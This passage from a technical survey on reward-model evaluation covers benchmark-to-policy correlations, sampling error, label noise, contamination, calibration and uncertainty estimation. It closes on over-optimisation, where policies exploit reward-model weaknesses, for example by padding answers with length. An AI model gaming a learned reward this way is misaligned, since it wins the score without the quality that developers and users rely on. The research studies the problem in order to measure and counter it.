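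The researchers then used each of nine reward models to label training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 outputs, and the researchers labeled the highest-scoring output as chosen and an output at a random rank as rejected. They trained a policy on each reward model's data with DPO and put the nine policies on Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes comparing them with each other and with three models that had not had this training.

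Reward models' accuracy on the human votes had a correlation of 0.77 with the final ratings of the policies trained on them. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers used each reward model's scores in its weaker categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one category. However, 0.80 was the highest result from the many ways they tried of combining the categories.

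A reward model's ability to rank the 20 language models overall had almost no correlation with its policy's rating. A reward model can get such a ranking right just by recognising the better language models. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings, but all nine reward models were popular and high-scoring, so the range of scores was narrow.

#### A controlled experiment with altered labels

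Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same language model, each time flipping a different share of the training labels. They treated each in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold reward, then calculated:

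ratio = (gold reward with the proxy − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward with the gold model − gold reward at the start)

If the gold reward starts at 1.0 and reaches 3.0 with the gold model but only 2.5 with the proxy, the ratio is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. Across proxies, accuracy on the first RewardBench had a Spearman correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree and ignores the size of the gaps between models. Proxies with similar accuracy could still give quite different policies.

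Wen and colleagues also varied the test data. Rewriting the test prompts weakened the correlation for PPO, but rewording them without changing their meaning had little effect for best-of-N. Using only the policy's own outputs lowered the correlation for best-of-N to 0.64 and raised it slightly for PPO, to 0.65. On-policy tests may still be necessary in other cases. Randomly flipped labels probably damage a reward model's judgement of all outputs in much the same way, so the source of the test outputs would matter little, but a reward model with a specific bias might fail only on the kind of output that a particular policy produces.

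The quality of the test outputs mattered more. For best-of-N, the most predictive pairs contained a middling output and a poor one. For PPO, which moves the policy further, they contained a very good output and a middling one. With five outputs per prompt, the best measure reached 0.68 for best-of-N and 0.69 for PPO, compared with 0.64 for both with ordinary pairs. But when the researchers kept the number of human comparisons fixed, extra outputs brought no significant advantage for PPO.

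#### Personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tested whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains one answer written to meet a user's stated criteria and one written to avoid them. The best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly in 72 to 76 per cent of pairs, depending on the subject. Its accuracy rose to 98 to 99 per cent when it was given the user's history and criteria.

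The reward models did better than chance even though they normally saw no information about the user. Ma and colleagues explain that many personal criteria overlap with general good advice. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general. Human raters gave them between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, relevance and factual accuracy, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. A simple classifier using only the frequencies of 150 common function words could tell chosen from rejected answers in 61 to 65 per cent of cases. The researchers take this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but it is well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so writing style may explain part of the reward models' accuracy.

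One study compared six reward models' accuracy on a benchmark with their results in best-of-16 selection and PPO. The policy had 0.5 billion parameters, and PPO ran without a KL penalty. A larger language model judged the answers by the users' criteria. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and these results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest benchmark accuracy but came second in both uses.

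They emphasise another measure, NDCG, which was 0.92 and 0.93. NDCG gives most weight to the top of a ranking, and InternLM2-7B ranked first of the six models on the benchmark and in both uses. This raises NDCG even though much of the remaining order was wrong.

### Why the correlations differ

| Study | Reward models | Use | Standard for the result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven automatic tests | 0.87 |
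| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Votes by Arena visitors | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 (90 pairings) | Best-of-N | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 (90 pairings) | PPO | Another reward model | 0.61 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Language model with users' criteria | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Language model with users' criteria | 0.37 |

Malik et al. and Frick et al. report Pearson correlations and the other figures are Spearman correlations, but this is not the main reason the figures differ.

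One important reason is the range of reward models in the comparison. Calculated from Malik and colleagues' published PPO results, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the trained policy's scores is 0.72 for all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three trained on flipped labels. Those three scored so low on both measures that including them reverses the sign of the correlation. A study that includes very bad reward models mostly tests whether a benchmark can be used to identify them, but developers choosing among good reward models need the correlation within that group.

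How much a held-out test can show also depends on how developers use the reward model. Best-of-N chooses among outputs that the starting policy already produces, so the reward model mostly needs to rank those outputs well. PPO changes the policy's outputs, so the reward model has to score text that differs from the text in the test. Ma and colleagues did not find a lower correlation for PPO, but they had too few reward models to detect such a difference.

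Predictions should also be better when the test resembles the final standard. Frick and colleagues used Arena votes for both the test and the final standard. Wen and colleagues used proxy and gold models that had the same base model and differed mainly in how many labels the researchers had flipped. By contrast, Malik and colleagues compared accuracy on one set of tasks with performance on others, although many of the skills overlapped.

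Finally, small studies give very uncertain correlations. A correlation of 0.77 from nine reward models has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. For a correlation of 0.87 from 113 reward models, the interval is about 0.82 to 0.91, or somewhat wider because many of those models are closely related. With six reward models, a random ranking would reach a Spearman correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues calculated narrow intervals for each reward model's accuracy, using 767 to 1,074 pairs per subject, but this does not make the correlation more certain, because it still depends on only six models.

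### Sampling error

The remaining problems affect any accuracy test, including the step-level benchmarks for process reward models. The simplest is that a test contains a limited number of prompts. If a reward model is right with probability p on each of n independent prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The precise instruction following domain of RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts. At 50 per cent accuracy, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/160), or 7.7 percentage points, so a measured score of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 42 to 58. Halving the margin would require four times as many prompts.

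The average over all six domains is more precise. If a reward model scored 75 in each, and the Ties score behaved like an ordinary accuracy, the average would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points. That is larger than the 2.0-point gap between the two highest scores Malik and colleagues report, 84.1 and 82.1.

Testing two reward models on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because prompts that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better. Suppose one model gets 90 of 160 prompts right and the other gets 80, a difference of 6.3 points. If only the first model is right on 20 prompts and only the second is right on 10, the margin of error for that difference is 6.6 points. If those counts are 40 and 30, the margin is 10.2 points. The totals are the same in both cases, so developers should publish the results for every prompt as well as the total.

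### Errors in the test labels

Suppose a reward model picks the truly better output 90 per cent of the time, but 20 per cent of the test labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If 20 per cent of the test labels are wrong, a reward model that is 90 per cent accurate will appear 74 per cent accurate, and a perfect one will appear 80 per cent accurate. In general, with true accuracy a and label error rate e, the measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. A developer who knows e can recover the true accuracy as (measured accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e), which in this example is 0.54/0.6, or 0.9.

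Label noise also makes reward models harder to tell apart. If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, true accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent appear as 74 and 68 per cent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, so a developer needs almost three times as many pairs to measure it with the same relative precision.

The correction fails when the reward model makes the same mistakes as the labellers. In the extreme case, the labellers also mislabelled every pair that the reward model gets wrong. The reward model's measured accuracy is then 90 per cent, higher than the 80 per cent that a perfect reward model would get. Shared mistakes are particularly likely when the same people labelled both the training and the test data with the same bias, for example towards long answers.

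A remedy is to have several annotators independently relabel a random sample of the test. Their rate of agreement can be used to estimate their error rate. For example, if two annotators each make errors on 20 per cent of pairs, independently of each other, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, of pairs. The estimated error rate will be too low if the annotators share a bias, so a smaller sample should also go to experts who can check facts and take more time. For matters of taste, a minority choice is not an error, and the test should report how people's choices divide.

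Labels from language models need the same checks. For the factuality domain of RewardBench 2, GPT-4o classified the outputs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to pick the most accurate of the four. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30 per cent of items on which the two models disagreed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had therefore picked the labelled answer in every remaining item, yet it scored only 73.3 per cent on this domain when they later tested it as a judge. The gap may be due to the different question in the later prompt, but it shows how much a model's verdict can depend on its instructions. Two models may also agree on a wrong label, and a model may reach a correct verdict for poor reasons, a fault that R-Align is designed to reduce.

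### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its prompts, outputs or close copies of them were in the training data. The reward model can then score well by memorization. Malik and colleagues made sure that no prompts in RewardBench 2 overlapped with twenty widely used tests of language models. Shared questions therefore cannot inflate the correlation between reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 and the trained policies' scores on those tests. However, RewardBench 2 is public, so someone could still train a reward model on it.

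A benchmark can also lose value without direct copying, if developers repeatedly adjust their training to raise the score. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models without tuning them to the first RewardBench or to RewardBench 2, and the models ranked similarly on both. The rankings agreed less closely for other developers' models, which the researchers see as a possible sign that those developers had optimised for the older benchmark.

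Developers can search their training data for exact and near copies of test prompts and outputs, remove any they find, and retrain. They should also keep a private test set and replace it from time to time. Frick and colleagues point out that they can collect new votes from Arena whenever they want, which also keeps the prompts and language models up to date.

Rewording the test answers is another way to check whether a reward model relies on their exact wording. Ma and colleagues had a language model rewrite every answer in their benchmark without changing its meaning. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so these models were not relying on the exact wording. A large drop would have suggested that they had memorised answers or used a stylistic shortcut, although errors introduced by the rewriting could also lower accuracy.

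### Choosing the best of many

Developers often train several reward models, test them all and report the highest score, which tends to overstate that model's accuracy. Suppose 20 reward models all have a true accuracy of 50 per cent on a domain with 160 prompts. If their errors are independent, the highest measured score will be about 57 per cent on average, purely by chance. The bias is smaller when the models make similar errors, as different versions of one model usually do.

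The same problem affects results from trained policies. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) from several training settings in their PPO experiments. Choosing the best checkpoint is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 54.1 to about 60, but it is another reason to ignore the differences among scores from 59.5 to 60.7.

The remedy is to choose the reward model on one part of the data and test it once on another part that was not used to choose it. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes a similar split for language models that judge answers using written guidance. The split left out the Ties domain, used 100 prompts from each of the other five domains to develop the guidance, and kept the remaining 1,263 prompts for testing.

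The split leaves only 60 prompts for precise instruction following, which gives a margin of error of almost 13 points at 50 per cent accuracy. The resulting average is not directly comparable with the official RewardBench 2 score, because it covers five domains and fewer prompts. Anyone quoting a RewardBench 2 score should therefore state which prompts it covers.

### Several pairs from one prompt

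The formula for the margin of error assumes that every test item is independent. Pairs from the same prompt usually are not. If a reward model misunderstands a question, it will probably misjudge several pairs of answers to it. For m pairs per prompt, the variance of the measured accuracy is larger than the formula assumes by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the results for two pairs from the same prompt. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they are always both right or both wrong.

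For their correctness test, Frick and colleagues sampled five pairs from each set of 32 outputs. A subject with 512 such sets would have 2,560 pairs, and the ordinary formula gives a margin of 1.9 points at 50 per cent accuracy. If ρ were 0.5 (an invented value), the variance would be three times as large and the margin 3.4 points, about the same as for 850 independent pairs. With the same ρ and the 36 pairs that come from ranking nine outputs, the variance would be 18.5 times as large, so each prompt's pairs would give about as much precision as two independent ones.

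To correct for this, a developer can calculate the accuracy for each prompt first and use the variation between prompts to estimate the margin of error. Alternatively, the developer can use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of prompts with replacement, keeps all the pairs from each and recalculates the accuracy. The spread of the recalculated accuracies gives the margin. If a prompt appears more than once with outputs from different language models, all its pairs should be grouped together. RewardBench 2 mostly avoids the problem by counting a single result for each prompt.

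## Calibration and uncertainty of reward scores

Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks outputs correctly but does not measure how confident its predictions are. A model that gives the better output a 0.51 probability of being preferred has the same accuracy as one that gives it 0.99. The difference matters when a developer acts on the probability, for example by sending doubtful answers to a human reviewer. A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies.

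### What each kind of score should match

A preference reward model gives two outputs the scores r₁ and r₂, and predicts that a person will choose the first with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). It is calibrated if people choose the first output in 75 per cent of the pairs for which it predicts 0.75, and likewise for every other value. Calibration measured this way applies to the people who supplied the labels.

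An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a finished answer is correct. If it is calibrated, 75 per cent of the answers it scores at 0.75 are correct. Each of those answers is either right or wrong, so the 0.75 describes the proportion of correct answers in the group.

For process reward models (PRMs), *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines the success probability of an unfinished solution as the chance that a given language model, continuing from the question and the steps so far, will reach the correct answer. Researchers can estimate this probability with rollouts, the repeated completions also used to label steps. A PRM trained to judge whether steps are valid has a different target, so its scores can be poor estimates of success probability even when it judges steps accurately.

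### Two measures and a way to fool one of them

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. It then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |average prediction − observed frequency|

Suppose an ORM scores 100 answers, and all the answers in a bin get the same score:

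| Score | Answers | Correct | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09. A variant called average calibration error (ACE) gives every bin the same weight, regardless of how many predictions it contains.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each prediction and the result, where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Calculating it doesn't require sorting predictions into bins. For a prediction of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The Brier score for all 100 answers is 0.201.

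Suppose another model gives every answer a score of 0.6. Sixty of the 100 answers are correct, so its ECE is zero, even though its scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Its Brier score is 0.24, which is worse than the ORM's 0.201. But the Brier score doesn't measure only calibration. If the ORM's three scores matched the observed frequencies exactly, its Brier score would still be 0.1925, because those scores can't be used to predict individual results with certainty.

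A preference reward model can similarly get a perfect ECE by giving every output the same score, which makes it predict 0.5 for every pair. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates by researchers at ETH Zurich, explains that a calibration test should include each pair in both orders, since the order is arbitrary. The first output then wins exactly half the time, so the ECE is zero even though the model can't tell which output is better. Developers should therefore report calibration together with accuracy or the Brier score.

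### Calibration on RewardBench 2

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They left out two models trained with a different loss, and the Ties domain, where several answers can be correct. Each remaining prompt has four outputs, one of them correct. The Plackett-Luce formula turns the four scores into each output's probability of being the best. For example, scores of 2.0, 0.9, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 0.62, 0.21, 0.08 and 0.08. The paper prints the formula without exponentials, presumably as shorthand, since that version would not work for negative scores. Thies and colleagues pooled the predictions for all four positions and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) with ten bins of equal width.

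Well-calibrated models tended to have high benchmark scores, but not always, so a developer can't infer calibration from a leaderboard position. Calibration was most closely related to scores on Safety and on Focus, which tests whether an answer addresses the question, and least closely to scores on mathematics and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small mistake in those last two areas can make an answer completely wrong, so confidence tracks correctness less well. They did not test this explanation.

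The ECE is easy to misread on this benchmark. A model that scored all four outputs equally would give each a probability of 0.25, and exactly a quarter of them are correct, so its ECE would be zero. A model can also look underconfident because it learned from people who disagree. If 75 per cent of people choose the correct answer over a wrong one, a model that predicts this rate perfectly will give the correct answer a probability of 0.75, but the benchmark counts that answer as correct every time.

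Thies and colleagues prove that a reward model can be calibrated on pairs without being calibrated on choices among several outputs, and vice versa. In the earlier example, labellers split evenly between the rankings A-B-C and C-B-A. A reward model that scores all three outputs equally correctly predicts an even split on every pair, but it also predicts that a third of labellers will rank B first, when none do.

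### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Developers can correct a reward model's probabilities without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides the difference between two reward scores by a constant T before applying the logistic function, so the preference probability becomes σ((r₁ − r₂)/T). With T = 2, a score difference of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.90. A T above 1 moves all predictions towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. Developers choose the T that minimises the Brier score, or another measure of error, on labelled examples.

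Isotonic regression sorts the examples by score and fits a step function that never decreases, without assuming any particular shape of error. Suppose four groups of equal size, in order of rising score, have success rates of 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The second and third rates are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.5, and leaves the other two unchanged.

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression both need labelled examples that developers did not use to train the reward model or to test the corrected version. The labels must record what the score is supposed to predict: people's choices for preference probabilities, checked answers for an outcome reward model, and the results of repeated completions for a process reward model's success probability. Temperature scaling estimates only one number, while isotonic regression estimates a value for each step of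 its fitted curve and can fit chance variation if there are few examples.

Dividing every score by the same positive number does not change their order, so best-of-N selects the same answer and pairwise accuracy stays the same. Isotonic regression can create ties, as in the example, but never reverses two scores. If a reward model scores a wrong answer above the right one, neither correction will put the right answer ahead, though the model's confidence in the wrong answer may fall.

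Calibrating step scores before combining them can change how solutions rank. In the earlier discussion of PRMs, one solution had step scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.97, and another had ten steps scored at 0.93 each. The products are 0.54 and 0.48 respectively, so the shorter solution ranks first. Temperature scaling with T = 0.5 changes the products to 0.69 and 0.95, so the longer solution ranks first.

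### Process reward models that overestimate success

Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team, with six policies. To build a calibration set, they sampled 500 problems from the MATH training set. Each policy wrote eight solutions per problem, then generated eight completions from the end of every step in each solution. If solutions average ten steps, that takes 320,000 completions per policy.

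The PRM usually overestimated the chance of success measured from the completions. To correct this, Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small number of added weights so that the PRM predicted the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success rate. The loss for the 10th percentile penalises a prediction that is 0.1 too high nine times as much as one that is 0.1 too low. This pushes the prediction down to a level that the true rate should exceed about 90 per cent of the time.

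The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after fine-tuning, with the 50th percentile as the corrected prediction. The MATH500 problems resemble the calibration problems. The 60 AIME problems are from the 2024 and 2025 editions of a harder mathematics competition.

| Policy | MATH500: correct in one attempt | ECE before | ECE after | AIME: correct in one attempt | ECE before | ECE after |
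|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

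The correction lowered the ECE in every row, but only slightly for the Qwen policies on MATH500. Their ACE there rose in two cases, from 0.098 to 0.123 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.110 to 0.113 for R1-Qwen-7B. The lowest figure in the table, 0.004, is for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME. That policy almost never solves an AIME problem, so a model that always predicted failure would do about as well.

Some of the overestimation may come from the PRM's training labels. The Qwen team counted a step as correct if at least one of eight completions succeeded, so a PRM that predicted these labels perfectly would overestimate the success rate.

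Temperature scaling and isotonic regression worked best where the errors were mostly in one direction, as with Llama-3.2-1B, and typically failed on AIME. Both methods correct a prediction using only its score, whereas the fine-tuned PRM can also use the subject of the question and the position of the step.

Calibration matters here because a developer can use the success probability to decide how many answers to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is:

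N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

For C = 0.99, this gives 7 attempts if p is 0.5 and 44 if p is 0.1. If a PRM predicts 0.5 when p is actually 0.1, the developer would sample 7 answers and have only a 52 per cent chance that at least one is correct.

Park and colleagues found a similar failure when they let the PRM set the number of samples, up to 64. With the original scores, the method drew about one answer per question, and Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.8 per cent of MATH500. With the corrected 10th-percentile scores, the method used 64 per cent of the full budget and the model solved 46.2 per cent, close to the 47.6 per cent it solved with best-of-64. On AIME the corrected scores saved few samples, and the method used 91 to 100 per cent of the full budget on average, depending on the policy.

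### Preferences that do not reveal frequencies

A model can predict the results of comparisons well and still give wrong probabilities for the outcomes being compared. Suppose three outcomes lie on a line in the order A, B, C. A and C each happen half the time, and B never happens. After each event, a judge sees two of the outcomes and picks the one closer to what happened. B beats A whenever C happens and beats C whenever A happens, so it wins half of its comparisons with each. A and C also split evenly. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives all three the same strength. A developer who reads those strengths as frequencies would give B a probability of one third, even though B never happens.

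Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, measured this effect in a simulation where a robot arm pushes a small cube past an object it should not touch. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads a description of the push and assigns a probability to each of 12 possible outcomes, nine of which count as hazards. The outcome depends partly on friction, delay and position error, which the description omits. The researchers ran all 80 combinations of these for every push, so they knew how often each outcome occurred. After training on these frequencies, the model's estimates of the hazard probability were off by an average of only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts.

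They then continued training with the Bradley-Terry loss on choices by a truthful judge. With 64 comparisons per push, the probability assigned to outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produced rose from 0.8 per cent to 39.0 and 43.1 per cent in two runs. More comparisons did not fix this. The probability was already 33.1 per cent with 16 comparisons per push, and the loss reaches its minimum at 37.9 per cent. With the same comparisons, a loss that included the judge's rule for choosing left only 0.5 and 0.6 per cent on such outcomes. That loss helps find the cause, but developers rarely know the exact rule people use to choose.

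The robot carried out a push if the predicted hazard probability was at most 0.23. With that threshold, the share of pushes it wrongly rejected rose from 1.7 per cent to 12.8 and 13.2 per cent. A new threshold removed the loss of utility, because the model still ranked the pushes by risk fairly well, but choosing it required the true frequencies that the comparisons were supposed to replace. Four of the 12 outcomes counted as hazards but were physically impossible. When Shi and colleagues removed them, the excess probability on outcomes that never occurred was still 29 percentage points, but the average loss of utility fell below 1 point.

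The experiment covers one simulated task, one small model and one judge with a known rule. The model predicts physical events and is not an RLHF reward model, so the figures do not estimate errors in reward models. They do support the narrower conclusion that evidence that Bradley-Terry scores predict people's choices does not justify reading the scores as probabilities that an answer is correct.

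### Disagreement among people and ignorance in the model

A preference probability of 0.5 can have two causes. People may be evenly divided, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, or the reward model may have been trained on too little relevant data to predict what they prefer, which is epistemic uncertainty. More labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty, so an even split of opinion is not a reason to buy more labels for that pair.

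Several reward models trained on the same data can help to separate the two. Suppose two models both predict 0.5. They agree that people are divided. If one predicts 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average is again 0.5, but the models disagree about what people want. *RewardUQ* gives the standard decomposition:

total variance = variance of the models' predictions + average of p(1 − p)

The total is 0.25 in both cases. When both models predict 0.5, all of it comes from the second term, which represents disagreement among people. When they predict 0.1 and 0.9, the first term is 0.16 and the second is 0.09, so most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models. This split is unreliable if both models learned the same mistake, because they will agree and the first term will be close to zero.

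The decomposition also depends on an assumption about rewards. The Bradley-Terry model gives each output one fixed true reward and represents people's disagreement only as randomness in their choices. Reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each output treat some of that randomness as variation in the reward itself, which moves the predicted preference probabilities closer to 0.5.

### Ensembles and Laplace approximations

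An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same output. Their average serves as the score and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. Training many large networks is expensive, so developers usually share most of the weights. *RewardUQ* compares three such methods:

- Several small networks read the hidden state of one frozen language model. The ETH researchers used 20 and kept each close to its random starting point, so that they would not all become alike.
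- Several sets of small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, change the language model's layers in different ways. They used eight.
- A single model trained with direct preference optimisation scores an output 20 times, each time with a different random part of its final hidden state switched off. This is Monte Carlo dropout.

The Bradley-Terry loss is a problem for ensembles because it does not fix the overall level of the scores. One network might score two outputs at 2.0 and 0.9, and another might score them at 102.0 and 100.9. Both imply the same preference probability, but the standard deviation of the scores for each output is very large. The ETH researchers therefore added a penalty that keeps scores centred on zero.

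A Laplace approximation needs only one reward model. It describes the plausible weights by a normal distribution centred on the weights that fit the data best. The distribution is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data determine the weights well there, and wide where the loss is nearly flat and many values would fit about equally well.

In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, only the linear head has uncertain weights. If z is the hidden state of an output, its uncertainty is:

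u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ (z_chosen − z_rejected)(z_chosen − z_rejected)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training pairs, and λ sets how strongly the method favours small weights. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, one for length and one for legal detail. In each of 100 training pairs, the two outputs differ by 1 in length and not at all in legal detail. With λ = 1, H is 101 for length and 1 for legal detail. An output with z = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.10, and one with z = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. The second is more uncertain because legal detail never differed within a training pair.

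### What RewardUQ found

Each method gives an output a score and an interval around it. If one output scores 2.0 ± 0.3 and another 0.9 ± 0.4, the difference lies between 0.4 and 1.8, so the probability of preferring the first lies between 0.60 and 0.86. *RewardUQ* calls this prediction confident because the two score intervals do not overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all test pairs with a confident and correct prediction, and the confident-false rate is the share with a confident and wrong one.

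Expected bound calibration error measures how far an interval's lower bound exceeds the observed frequency, or its upper bound falls short of it. If the lower bounds in a bin average 0.60 and people choose the first output 55 per cent of the time, the error in that bin is 0.05. If they choose it 70 per cent of the time, the error is zero. This measure has to be read together with the confident-true rate, because extremely wide intervals would also have no error, but they would overlap for every pair and the confident-true rate would be zero.

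The ETH researchers built reward models from general Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork reward models, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They trained these models on three datasets and tested them on the first RewardBench. The Laplace method did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on the UltraFeedback data.

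Model size and the starting model affected the results most. Starting from a Skywork reward model gave higher accuracy and a higher confident-true rate than starting from a general language model. The advantage was largest for the Laplace method and the ensemble of small networks, which leave the language model frozen and depend on its hidden states. The comparison does not separate the effect of the starting model from that of the 26 million extra pairs. Increasing model size brought diminishing gains on a score that combines the two rates, because the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose.

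Expected calibration error was typically below 0.10 and bound calibration error below 0.04. Bound calibration error rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the general 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers attribute this rise to overfitting. The smallest models often predicted probabilities near 0.5, so their low calibration errors do not mean they separated good outputs from bad ones.

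The researchers also chose by hand how many standard deviations each interval covers, using 2 for the ensemble of small networks and for dropout, and 0.5 for the Laplace method. Wider intervals lower both the confident-true and the confident-false rate, so the comparison between methods partly reflects these choices. The researchers did not train any policy with the uncertainty estimates, but others have used ensembles to counter over-optimisation.

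### Other policies and other domains

A calibration result describes an average over the test outputs. Suppose an ORM gives 0.75 to equal numbers of mathematics and law answers, and all of the mathematics answers but only half of the law answers are correct. The score matches the 75 per cent of answers that are correct overall, but if a developer uses the ORM only for law, just 50 per cent of the answers scored at 0.75 will be correct. A new policy can cause the same problem within one subject, for example by writing wrong answers in a polished style that the ORM scores highly because correct answers often had it.

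Park and colleagues' table shows that the expected calibration error (ECE) of a process reward model (PRM) changes with both the policy and the problem set. On the same MATH500 problems, the original PRM's ECE ranged from 0.098 to 0.279 depending on the policy. For R1-Qwen-7B, it rose from 0.110 on MATH500 to 0.508 on AIME. PRMs are also difficult to calibrate because the correct success probability depends on which policy will finish the solution, and the PRM's input does not identify that policy.

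Selecting answers by score can ruin calibration even if the policy and the prompts stay the same. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard. Every answer to an easy prompt is correct and scores 0.9. Every answer to a hard prompt is wrong, with one in nine scoring 0.9 and the rest scoring 0. Across all answers, nine in ten of those that score 0.9 are correct and none of those that score 0 are, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. Best-of-16 sampling draws 16 answers to each prompt and selects the one with the highest score. For 85 per cent of the hard prompts, at least one of the 16 wrong answers scores 0.9, so only 54 per cent of the selected answers with that score are correct. Developers who want to use the scores of selected answers as probabilities therefore need to measure calibration on selected answers.

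## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward

Choosing the output with the highest score gives a score that is too high on average, even if the reward model has no systematic bias. Suppose true quality and scoring error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 16 outputs has an expected score of about 2.5. Because quality and error have equal variance, on average only half of that score, about 1.25, is true quality, and the other half is scoring error.

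A larger search makes the gap wider. With 1,000 outputs, the winner's expected score is 4.6 and its expected quality 2.3. Gao and colleagues give the general rule:

expected quality gain = score gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the error has three times the variance of quality, the highest-scoring of 16 outputs has an average score of 3.5 but an expected quality of only 0.88. The rule is exact if quality and error are both normal, and nearly exact if quality is normal and the error stays within narrow limits. Under these conditions, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so selection error alone cannot explain why the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

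A second reward model with independent errors would give the winner of 16 outputs an average score of 1.25, which is the winner's true average reward. But two reward models trained on the same labels rarely have independent errors.

### Outputs unlike the labelled ones

Another problem is that training moves the policy towards outputs that the labelled data did not cover. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers past the point where extra text helps. In other experiments, they observed optimised policies writing very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

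Length can also mislead a reward model. Informative answers tend to be long, so the model may learn to reward length itself, and a policy can then raise its score by writing longer answers that add no information. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as part of a general pattern. Early in training, a high proxy reward usually accompanies real quality, but strong optimisation leads the policy to produce rare kinds of output, for which superficial features mostly determine the score.

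The problem is worse in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N because training changes the policy in many small steps that add up, so the trained policy can produce outputs that the starting policy almost never would.

### Where the gold reward peaks

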